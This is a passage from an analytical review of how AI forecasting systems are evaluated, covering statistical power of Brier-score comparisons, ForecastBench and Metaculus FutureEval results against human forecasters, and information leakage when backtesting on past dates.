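Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is lower, and so better, by 0.07 if the event happens, but higher by 0.13 if it doesn't. On average, the first forecaster's score is better by 0.01 per question, which is hard to detect when the difference on any single question is at least seven times as large.

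BTF-2 gives a realistic idea of how many questions are needed to detect a difference between two models. Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same research summaries and prompt. On 1,417 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score was 0.009 lower (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.016).

That interval extends 0.007 in each direction, which is 1.96 standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.0036. A test has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. With about 1,400 questions, that is a difference of 0.01 between two such models. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many questions.

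| True difference in Brier score | Questions for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 350 |
| 0.01 | about 1,400 |
| 0.005 | about 5,700 |
| 0.004 | about 8,900 |

Liptay and colleagues write that BTF-2 detects differences of 0.004. For the Gemini pair, a true difference of that size would produce a significant result only about one time in five. The claim is more reasonable for systems with very similar forecasts. Liptay and colleagues' best system beat the average of four agents by 0.007, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.011, so in that comparison a gap slightly above 0.004 would just reach significance.

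These numbers hold only if both systems answer the same questions, because surprising outcomes then affect both scores and largely cancel out in the comparison. In Bosse and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on 1,499 questions, with an interval of 0.123 to 0.146. With that much variation and no difficulty adjustment, detecting a difference of 0.01 between two systems that answer separate sets of questions would take roughly 8,000 questions for each.

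Smaller tests measure differences between forecasters less precisely. If the gap between two models varies from question to question about as much on FABench as it did for the Gemini pair, 287 questions are enough to detect a difference of about 0.022, or around 2.5 points on the Brier Index, but the top five models in FABench were within 1.2 points of one another. Metaculus compares bots with its Pro Forecasters on around 100 questions per tournament. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, gives the bots' average head-to-head score for the third quarter of 2024 as −11.3, with an interval from −21.8 to −0.7, so the bots could have been far behind the Pro Forecasters or almost level with them.

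A large set of forecasts can also include only a few of one type. ForecastBench gives market and dataset questions equal weight in its overall score. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, compared with 521 forecasts on dataset questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each dataset forecast.

### Why correlated questions count for less

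All these calculations treat the questions as independent, but some are related. Bosse and colleagues' set, from which BTF-2 takes its questions, includes several about the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season. They ask whether there will be at least 15 named storms, whether there will be at least four major hurricanes, and whether total storm energy will pass a given level. An agent that predicts a busy season will probably be right on all three or wrong on all three, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated questions.

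If n questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation r, the standard formula for the equivalent number of independent questions is n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r). With 1,400 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the test is equivalent to about 500 independent questions. Resampling individual questions treats them as independent, which makes the resulting confidence interval too narrow.

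Bosse and colleagues tried to keep their questions varied. They removed duplicates, then had a language model compare random pairs of questions from the same topic. It rated 70% of the pairs as completely different and only 2% as quite similar. But the outcomes of seemingly unrelated questions can still depend on the same event. A government shutdown in the United States, for instance, can delay statistics, regulatory decisions and court cases at once.

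### How a leaderboard can reward gambling

Under a strictly proper rule, honest forecasts get the best score on average, but they don't necessarily give the best chance of finishing first. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a long series of coin tosses. A hidden fair coin decides whether all the coins in the series land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. Before the first toss, the honest forecast for each coin is 50%. The table gives the average log score per toss.

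| Forecast of heads on every toss | If the coins favour heads | If the coins favour tails | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best score on average but, over a long series, finishes second to one of the two gamblers whichever way the outcome goes. The same can happen when many questions depend on one event. In September 2024, an honest forecast about American policy in 2025 had to allow for either candidate winning the presidential election. An agent that treated one candidate's victory as certain would have done very well or very badly on dozens of questions at once, and only the agents that guessed right would have appeared at the top of the rankings.

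Some forecasters deliberately gamble to win contests. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who had set out to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than the accuracy of each answer. They doubt that current language models gamble in this way, because the models' forecasts are not consistent enough across related questions. Even without deliberate gambling, when many systems with different biases enter a contest, the one whose bias happened to suit the period tends to come first, and its score overstates its skill.

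Entering many times has a similar effect. Suppose a developer enters 50 equally good versions of an agent. If their scores vary independently by as much as the Gemini comparison implies, luck alone will put the best of the 50 about 0.006 ahead of their average on a test of 1,417 questions. That is more than half of the smallest difference the test can reliably detect.

Dominus tested 527 entries on the ForecastBench leaderboard against the market price on their questions, and 437 did significantly worse. The other 90 might have been as good as the price. If all 90 were, about two would look significantly better by chance. Two did, the median of the superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi, so chance alone could explain both results.

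Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system deserve a separate test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom FRI recruited for their earlier record, but a weaker one for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it ranked high on this same leaderboard.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing systems over several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the resolution dates must differ between periods, so that any one election is undecided in only one period. A system that gambles on such outcomes would then have to guess right several times in a row to score well.

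### Writing and resolving questions at scale

Bosse and colleagues used language-model agents that could search the web to write and resolve their 1,499 questions. When an expert working for them resolved 100 questions with help from AI tools, each took 13 minutes on average. At that rate, resolving the full set would have taken about 325 hours.

The process began with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, plus one revenue forecast for each company in the S&P 500 share index. An agent researched each text and suggested one to seven rough questions, 14,073 in total. Web access was important at this stage. In early trials without it, models invented sources for the answers and wrote a question about whether a space mission would take place by the end of 2025 when it had already been postponed to 2026.

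Another agent then gave each question precise rules. For example, a question about coal's share of American electricity generation in October 2025 specifies the official publication that will decide the answer and sets the threshold at 16.00%, so a figure of 15.98% cannot cause a dispute about rounding.

Separate agents checked whether each question rewarded research and judgment, whether its wording was unambiguous, and whether an agent could resolve it. A question needed the highest of four ratings on all three checks. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine of the original set.

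Human experts reviewed 149 of the questions that passed the automated checks. They accepted about three-quarters, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

An expert resolved 100 of Bosse and colleagues' automated questions by hand and annulled three, one because a government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the source named in the rules did not publish the necessary figures. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions are faulty, with an interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions, so the automated questions may be no better than those on Metaculus, but they are unlikely to be much worse.

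Three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions. When they disagreed, on 131 questions, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 also answered. Compared with the expert's 100 answers, the system got two Yes-or-No decisions wrong and missed two of the three annulments. Bosse and colleagues estimate its accuracy at about 95%.

The missed annulments suggest a systematic problem. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled no questions, and the full system annulled only 5 of the 1,499. If 3.9% are faulty, it should have annulled nearly 60, so most of the faulty questions probably stayed in the test with a Yes or No answer.

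Agents had the most trouble showing that something had not happened. A lack of news reports is enough to answer No if the event would be widely reported, as a US attack on Greenland would be. But another question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five names linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list under particular legal orders. Such additions may never make the news, and checking them requires searching a database. The Gemini agents found no reports and got the answer wrong.

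The choice of model also affects how questions are resolved. When asked whether a government web page had listed certain grants during a given period, Gemini accepted the page's "last updated" date as proof. In some runs, Opus looked up archived copies of the page from that period.

Even a few wrongly recorded answers can affect a comparison between agents. Suppose 2% of the recorded answers are wrong. An agent that put 95% on the true answer gets a squared error of 0.9025 instead of 0.0025 on each affected question, which adds 0.018 to its average score. For an agent that put 80% on the true answer, the same errors add 0.012. The difference favours the more cautious agent by 0.006, two-thirds of the gap between the two Gemini models.

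The log score is even more vulnerable to wrongly recorded answers, since a single one can lower a very confident forecaster's total score by more than hundreds of good forecasts raise it. Paleka and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, which are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. They calculate that if 2% of recorded answers are wrong at random, this forecaster would get a better average log score by never going below about 4% or above 96%, even when the true probability is more extreme.

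## Live tournaments against human forecasters

Two organisations run the main live comparisons between AI systems and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which has thousands of questions but last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024. Metaculus runs FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same week, but each season has only about 100 questions. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with the human forecasters in both.

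### How ForecastBench works

Each ForecastBench round now has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, based on sources such as Yahoo! Finance, Wikipedia and ACLED, a database of political violence and protests. One from September 2025, listed by Bastani and colleagues, asks whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold the 400-metre individual medley record a month later. Another asks whether the Philippines will have more riots over 30 days than its 30-day average for the previous year.

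FRI takes the other half of the questions, called market questions, from Polymarket, Metaculus and two other forecasting platforms. The same round included questions on whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether American health authorities would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

A dataset question comes with the latest value of the series, so a large part of forecasting it is finding out how often the series moves by the required amount in the time allowed. Market questions more often concern one-off events, which have no past record of this kind.

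There are two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard ranks models as their developers release them, without search or other tools. The tournament leaderboard accepts any system, including agents, combinations of several models, and models trained specially for forecasting. For each market question, systems on it also receive a market price that is typically about ten days old. The comparisons between superforecasters and the best AI come from the tournament leaderboard, so they measure whole systems more than the models inside them.

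A new system joins the leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, because FRI found that scores take about that long to stabilize. A preliminary leaderboard, which excludes market questions, lists systems once 225 of their dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days.

### From a clear human lead to a near tie

In the first comparison, in 2024, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.026 better than the best model's. By October 2025 the gap was 0.020. Bastani and colleagues reported scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The superforecasters' score was 68% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd.

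GPT-4.5's score probably overstates its ability, since on market questions it mostly repeated the price in its prompt.

That October, FRI opened the tournament leaderboard to outside teams. In January 2026, Bastani and colleagues reported that two of the outside teams' systems had tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. xAI, which makes the Grok models, gave a preview version of Grok 4.20 tools to search the web, search posts on X, and run Python code, then averaged eight of its forecasts. A more elaborate system from the company Cassi splits a question into smaller ones, searches for material on each, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another uses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

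The superforecasters still led the nearest AI system on market questions in April, scoring 80.3 to its 75.8 on the Brier Index. Good Judgment converted these figures to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI system's error was roughly 50% larger. In May, AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters. The superforecasters still had the best overall score, but Cassi's system was close behind, with a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would put the superforecasters at least that far ahead about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Luck is a less convincing explanation for those gaps, though none meets the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical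 significance. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, because it can also result from having too little data to detect a real difference.

Cassi's system and an anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. That order could easily reverse, because few of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. The evidence is broader on dataset questions, where 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. The company Torchcast had the top three entries.

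In its announcement, FRI cautioned that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time, and that rankings may change as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The phrase "likely reached parity" in FRI's title fairly describes the best few systems, if readers don't take it to mean that those systems overtook human forecasters.

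### The dispute over the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment responded the same month with *Not So Fast* (2026), which objects that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with a "frozen human baseline" from a single exercise. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but FRI also lists the old baseline first among its own caveats. No one can check how the same people would have done on this year's questions, so it is unclear whether the baseline is too low.

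Good Judgment also argues that the exercise did not show superforecasters at their best. They had many questions and tight time limits, and an average of about eight of them forecast each question, while even a basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16. Good Judgment says they worked largely alone, which is an overstatement because they could discuss one another's forecasts partway through. But they did not work as a standing team that revises its forecasts as news arrives, and Good Judgment cites randomised research in which teams consistently beat individuals. An AI system that matches the superforecasters on ForecastBench could therefore still be less accurate than a well-run team of them.

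A reader of Bastani and colleagues' October post made the opposite complaint, that FRI was comparing a single model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This objection is weaker now that the leading entries are also combinations. The xAI system averages eight forecasts, and Cassi's combines several models. However, eight runs of one model probably share more blind spots than eight people do.

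Good Judgment objects that dataset questions suit machines because they come with long records and clear base rates, and because developers have now seen the templates and sources and can build systems to fit them. The superforecasters saw these questions for the first time in 2024. Good Judgment adds that some market questions are just as easy to research in a database, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

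FRI agrees about the dataset questions and says language models may have an advantage on them, so it treats Cassi's result on market questions as more important. If many of the market questions also reward looking up records, that result is weaker evidence of judgment about new situations. It would still count as a forecasting result, because the forecaster had to turn the climate or football records into a probability before the event.

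Early rankings have also been unreliable. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, and commentators took this as a sign that AI had caught up. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the models had fallen below the superforecasters. Good Judgment calls such a lead "noise in a small sample". FRI's own analysis, however, suggests that the early results are fairly stable. Some of the 17 entries that were ahead in July may have dropped back, but it is very unlikely that all of them have.

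Good Judgment defended human forecasters by pointing out that Metaculus' professionals had led the bots in every season "by a large margin". That was correct for the results available in July, which ended with the second quarter of 2025. In the next comparison, which Metaculus published in September 2026, the professionals' lead had almost disappeared.

FRI promised a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026, which would settle part of the argument, but the results do not seem to be out. On 19 November, blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) still cited FRI's July post for the claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best human forecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment says that repeating the 2024 design would only "reset the clock". It would prefer a continuing contest in which forecasters can update their forecasts, decision-makers nominate the questions,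 and everyone can see the forecasts.

FRI must also decide whether superforecasters in a new round may use AI tools, which was hardly an issue in 2024. Robert de Neufville observes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the best human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. If FRI allows the tools, the round will compare AI systems with people who have AI help, and if FRI forbids them, the round will test people without tools that many of them now normally use.

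### How FutureEval works

FutureEval avoids the problem of an old baseline because people and bots forecast at nearly the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* (Metaculus, 2026) describes the tournament that ran from 7 January to 15 April. Outside developers entered 111 bots and competed for $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus posed 327 questions and annulled 30, leaving 297. About 56% were yes-or-no questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The rest were multiple-choice or numeric, such as what the average American petrol price would be in April.

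A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes. A developer could improve a bot between questions but could hardly supervise it for the whole season.

Metaculus also entered 65 bots of its own to compare models. Nearly all follow the same short procedure. The bot runs a search and gives the model the results with a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt includes questions about how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each answer could come about, along with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model forecasts five times, and the bot submits a combination of the five forecasts.

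For the human comparison, Metaculus chose 100 of the questions at random and gave them to ten of its Pro Forecasters. One question was too ambiguous to score. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days, so they could use slightly more recent news than a Pro who had answered on the first day.

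Metaculus compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten Pros. It picked the bot team by ranking all the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer. Ranking them on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

### Head-to-head scores by season

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score per question. A negative score means the Pros did better. The summer 2026 figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* by Ben Wilson of Metaculus, published on 1 December. Its interval was calculated from his p-value.

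| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. A score of −1.25 means it gave about 99% as much.

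The bots showed no progress relative to the Pros over the first four seasons. If anything, they lost ground, although the intervals are wide enough to be consistent with a constant gap of about 15 points. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros' lead was far too large to be luck (p = 0.00001, according to Metaculus). Metaculus also ran a bot tournament that fall but gives no score against the Pros for it.

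The gap then closed almost entirely, narrowing by nearly 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. That change is about four standard errors, so luck is very unlikely to explain it. The questions were different, but the score is relative to the Pros, so easier questions alone would not produce such a jump. The further improvement from spring to summer is only one point, and a change at least that large would arise by chance more than three-quarters of the time.

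The summer result is the closest so far, but it is less precise than the spring one. Its interval runs from the bots giving the outcome 6% less probability than the Pros to 6% more. Results varied so much between questions that a true Pro lead of five points would usually go undetected. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that the bots match the Pros, though it does rule out a gap close to the size of 2025's.

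A team's score also depends on which bots are in it. In summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the ten best. In spring the top bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten bots did slightly better, but larger teams did worse. The errors in weak forecasts evidently don't cancel out. A carefully chosen group achieved the near tie, so a company that buys a single AI forecaster cannot assume it will do as well.

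In spring the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. The bot team trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, and led by 3.5 on numeric ones. The multiple-choice and numeric figures are rough because there were only 9 and 27 of those questions. A year earlier the bots had trailed on all three types, by 14.8, 32.9 and 23.2 points respectively.

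Numeric questions also gave bots a technical advantage unrelated to foresight. One question was about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, which has to be a whole number. Some developers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which a person drawing a curve on the website can't easily do. When Metaculus notices the problem, it converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage.

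### Individual people and individual bots

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and the bots individually on the shared questions. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. GreeneiBot2, which won the bot tournament, came tenth, and a bot from Preseen came eleventh, just ahead of the last Pro. In summer, the Pros held the top four places and six of the top ten.

The best people were still ahead of the best bots in both seasons, while the human and bot teams were almost tied. One likely reason is that the Pros could read one another's forecasts. Each Pro's answer already included some of what the other nine knew, so averaging the ten forecasts added less than averaging those of bots that worked separately. The individual ranking is therefore somewhat unfair to the bots, which could not see one another's answers.

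Missed questions also lowered some bots' rankings, since the ranking uses total points. Another Preseen bot averaged 23.2 points per question, which would have put it in the middle of the Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. The averages are also imprecise. The top Pro averaged 25.3, with an interval from 18.9 to 31.7, and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5, with an interval from 14.4 to 26.5.

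### The Metaculus Cup and other mixed contests

The Metaculus Cup ranks people and bots on one leaderboard. It runs once a season with about fifty questions, such as who would win Nepal's election. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) called this a statistical dead heat, on the grounds that every such contest involves a lot of luck.

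On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot was in the lead. De Neufville published the top five.

| Place | Forecaster | Person or bot | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | Person | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Person | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 |

Bots held five of the top ten places in the Cup's interim standings. The final order may differ, and de Neufville himself compares the Cup to an exhibition match. A year earlier he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, mainly because an agent can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's PDF files. For another, it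 followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

Bots have done well in a larger contest too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, GreeneiBot2 came 9th of 2,975 participants, most of them human, in the blog's forecasting contest. One of Metaculus' simple bots, which used OpenAI's older o1 model, came 11th.

Several of the same systems have done well on different sets of questions, so luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single good placing. Cassi's system ranked highest among AI systems on ForecastBench in July, finished sixth in FutureEval's spring bot tournament and was fourth in the Cup in August. GreeneiBot2 won that spring tournament and did well in the blog's contest. Preseen's bots came second and fifth in that contest, and the company also came third in the spring Cup. Because these were live tests, the record is good evidence of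 real foresight, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

It does not support Alexander's stronger claim, in his November post, that AI forecasters may already "beat" the best people. The human side scored slightly better overall on ForecastBench in July and in both FutureEval seasons of 2026. Alexander wrote before the summer results came out, but they don't support his claim either.

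### Do more capable models forecast better?

Bastani and colleagues call forecasting "a valuable proxy for general intelligence". If so, forecasting should improve as models get better at other things, and over several years it has. On ForecastBench, the adjusted Brier score fell from 0.131 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released almost two years later. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The rate was 0.036 a year on market questions when the prompt left out the market price, so including the price had obscured much of the progress.

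If the overall trend continued in a straight line, models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The January 2026 estimate gave the same month. This projection was about right. The July announcement came four months earlier, but the projection was for equal scores, and "statistically indistinguishable" scores may still differ.

Over shorter periods, release date is a poor guide to forecasting performance. In FutureEval's spring ranking of models given the same prompt, GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points, and the newer GPT-5.2 came third with 8.6. OpenAI's o3, which had clearly won in the second quarter of 2025, came fourth with 8.5. The intervals overlap, so the order among these models is uncertain, but o3 was still not far behind after a year of new releases. Metaculus suggests that a standard prompt may suit some models better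 than others.

A more direct check would compare forecasting scores with an index of general capability across many models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, republishes the ForecastBench scores, which would make this easy, but its benchmark page gives no correlation. The nearest figures come from Metaculus' survey of bot developers after the spring tournament. A bot's performance had a correlation of 0.42 with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, 0.20 with using at least one leading model, and about zero with using Claude Opus models. These correlations concern the choices of 58 developers, and skilled developers may also adopt new models sooner, so the survey is weak evidence of how closely forecasting follows general ability.

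Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems that forecasting companies build, and expects them to match the best human forecasters by the end of 2026.

### Why it is hard to explain a win

GreeneiBot2 uses two news and search services with deep-research modes, GPT-5 with web search, and a tool that takes screenshots of the pages named in a question's rules. It runs these in parallel and combines several forecasts. Any of these parts could be responsible for its success, and some may be useless. Metaculus reports the developer's description but declines to attribute the bot's success to any part of it.

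The win itself is also uncertain. The top ten bots in spring averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, and their intervals were about 8.5 points wide, so none was clearly better than the others. Seven of the ten developers were hobbyists. The January tie on ForecastBench between xAI's simple system and Cassi's elaborate one is similarly hard to interpret, because the two also used different models.

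Surveys of developers explain little about why some bots perform better than others. Metaculus tested 33 bot features for a link with performance, and four had p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce one or two. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. Many developers said research quality was the main bottleneck, but few had the means to run their own controlled comparisons.

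The best of Metaculus' simple bots came first in the first quarter of 2025, second in the following quarter, 14th that fall and 18th in spring 2026. Metaculus concludes that models have become much better at using the search tools and multi-step procedures that other developers build around them. That is plausible, but the bots also used different models. Of the ten best-placed developers who answered the survey, nine used GPT-5.4, while the best simple bot used GPT-5.1 throughout because Metaculus does not change its own bots during a season. The newer model may therefore explain some of the difference, but the tournament results can't show how much.

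## Replaying past dates without revealing the outcome

Nobody can rerun a tournament season with a different model. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a developer who changes a bot's prompt and learns months later whether the change helped. By then the news, the mix of questions and the rival bots have changed too.

In a replay, the old and new versions of an agent can answer the same questions from the same evidence. FutureSearch reported that one pass over the roughly 1,900 questions in BTF-3, the successor to BTF-2, took hours and cost about $2,000 at the time.

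Replaying past dates is difficult because information about the outcome can leak through the choice of questions, the text of web pages, the order of search results, or the model's training data.

### Questions that could only have gone one way

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues point out that she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a replay in 2025 could include this question with a known answer only if it had resolved as No. An agent that knows when the replay is taking place can work out the answer without knowing anything about her health.

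A model can infer the answer to a question from its inclusion in a test if only one answer could have been confirmed by the time of the replay. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's 2024 test had this flaw, according to Paleka and colleagues. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The test was limited to questions that had resolved by January 2024, and this one could have resolved by then only if the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the replay.

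FABench appears to break this rule. Its Polymarket questions had all resolved by 16 September, but one example Wang and colleagues give is "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?" That question could not resolve to No until the end of the month, so its inclusion implies that the answer was Yes. An agent that forecasts as of 1 July may not notice this, but such questions favour any model that leans towards Yes.

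Writing questions from later news reports causes a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right by exploiting such shortcuts.

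### Pages that change after their date

Many replays have relied on a search engine's date filter to hide later information. The filter uses the date attached to a page, but parts of the page may be newer.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of date-filtered search results that contained later information. One question, with a cutoff of 11 November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered results included a missile database that first appeared in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. They also included a 2016 article whose text contained nothing newer, but its list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023.

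Checking a page's stated date does not always catch later information. One page gave 2020 as its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by omission. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran covered 1951 to 2025 and listed no war, which answers the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) reported a similar leak in the search service Brave in *FutureSim*. Their agent, working on a simulated date of 30 January 2026, searched for the favourites in the women's Olympic downhill. Brave returned a fan-wiki page dated 9 January that listed the medallists from the race held on 8 February.

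### Search rankings shaped by later events

Even if every page still had its original text, a search engine would select and rank the pages using today's index and ranking system. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. One of the top results explained how the Electoral College works, a topic that had little to do with that date until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

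An agent could read only genuine old pages and still learn which topics were about to matter. It is hard to measure how much this helps because researchers rarely have a record of the original search ranking. Paleka and colleagues present these searches as strong hints rather than proof.

### What the model learned in training

Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's training data mainly to warn users that the model is unreliable about later events, and some of the data may be newer. GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and answered that it had no information about anything later. When Paleka and colleagues changed its instructions to state a November cutoff, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. This could have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit.

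Stated cutoffs can also be too late. Claude Opus 5 has a stated cutoff of May 2026, but FutureSearch found that it missed all five questions about May events such as the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision. Its recall of events faded around March.

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check does not work. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which the check would treat as a sign of leakage.

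A model's knowledge best reflects the world as it was shortly before its cutoff, so its forecasts get worse as that knowledge goes out of date. Leakage and fresh knowledge both improve scores on earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate the two effects, however many questions there are.

Even a vague memory of the outcome can greatly distort a model's score. Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would forecast 40% and the event happens, for a squared error of 0.36. If half-remembered news moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 70%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome leaves (1 − w)² of the original error. A model that cannot name an outcome when asked may therefore still score better for having read about it.

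Measuring leakage requires an outside reference. One method is to check for a sudden jump in error at a known training cutoff, because ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to compare the model with a second one whose training ended before the outcomes and whose knowledge ages in the same way. Using such methods, Zhang and Stadie found apparent leakage in one leading model. They found no significant leakage in five others that had looked suspicious under the simple comparison, although they could have missed small effects.

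### How much date filters let through

El Lahib and colleagues tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, collecting roughly 90 to 100 pages per question from each. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the outcome. At least one page directly gave the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Including strong clues raises the figures to 71% and 81%. The model's ratings matched human ratings on 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring categories.

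One experiment measured how pages containing later information affect forecasts, using 93 questions that each had at least one page giving the answer. The model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with only the pages free of later information. It fell to 0.108 with only the pages that contained strong clues or the answer. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary replay, because all 93 questions had a known leak and the model didn't see the 70 or so harmless pages that would normally appear alongside the revealing ones.

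Tao and colleagues had a better comparison, because they had recorded search results while their questions were still open. After 60 of the questions had settled, they repeated the same two searches for each, with and without a date filter. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the filtered results and from the original ones.

| Source of results | Outcome all but stated, no filter | Outcome all but stated, date filter | Brier score with date filter |
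|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 90% of questions | 92% of questions | 0.080 |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |

The same model scored 0.224 on the results recorded live from Tavily. Most of the apparent skill in the Exa row therefore came from reading the answer. Serper's improvement over the live score was not statistically significant.

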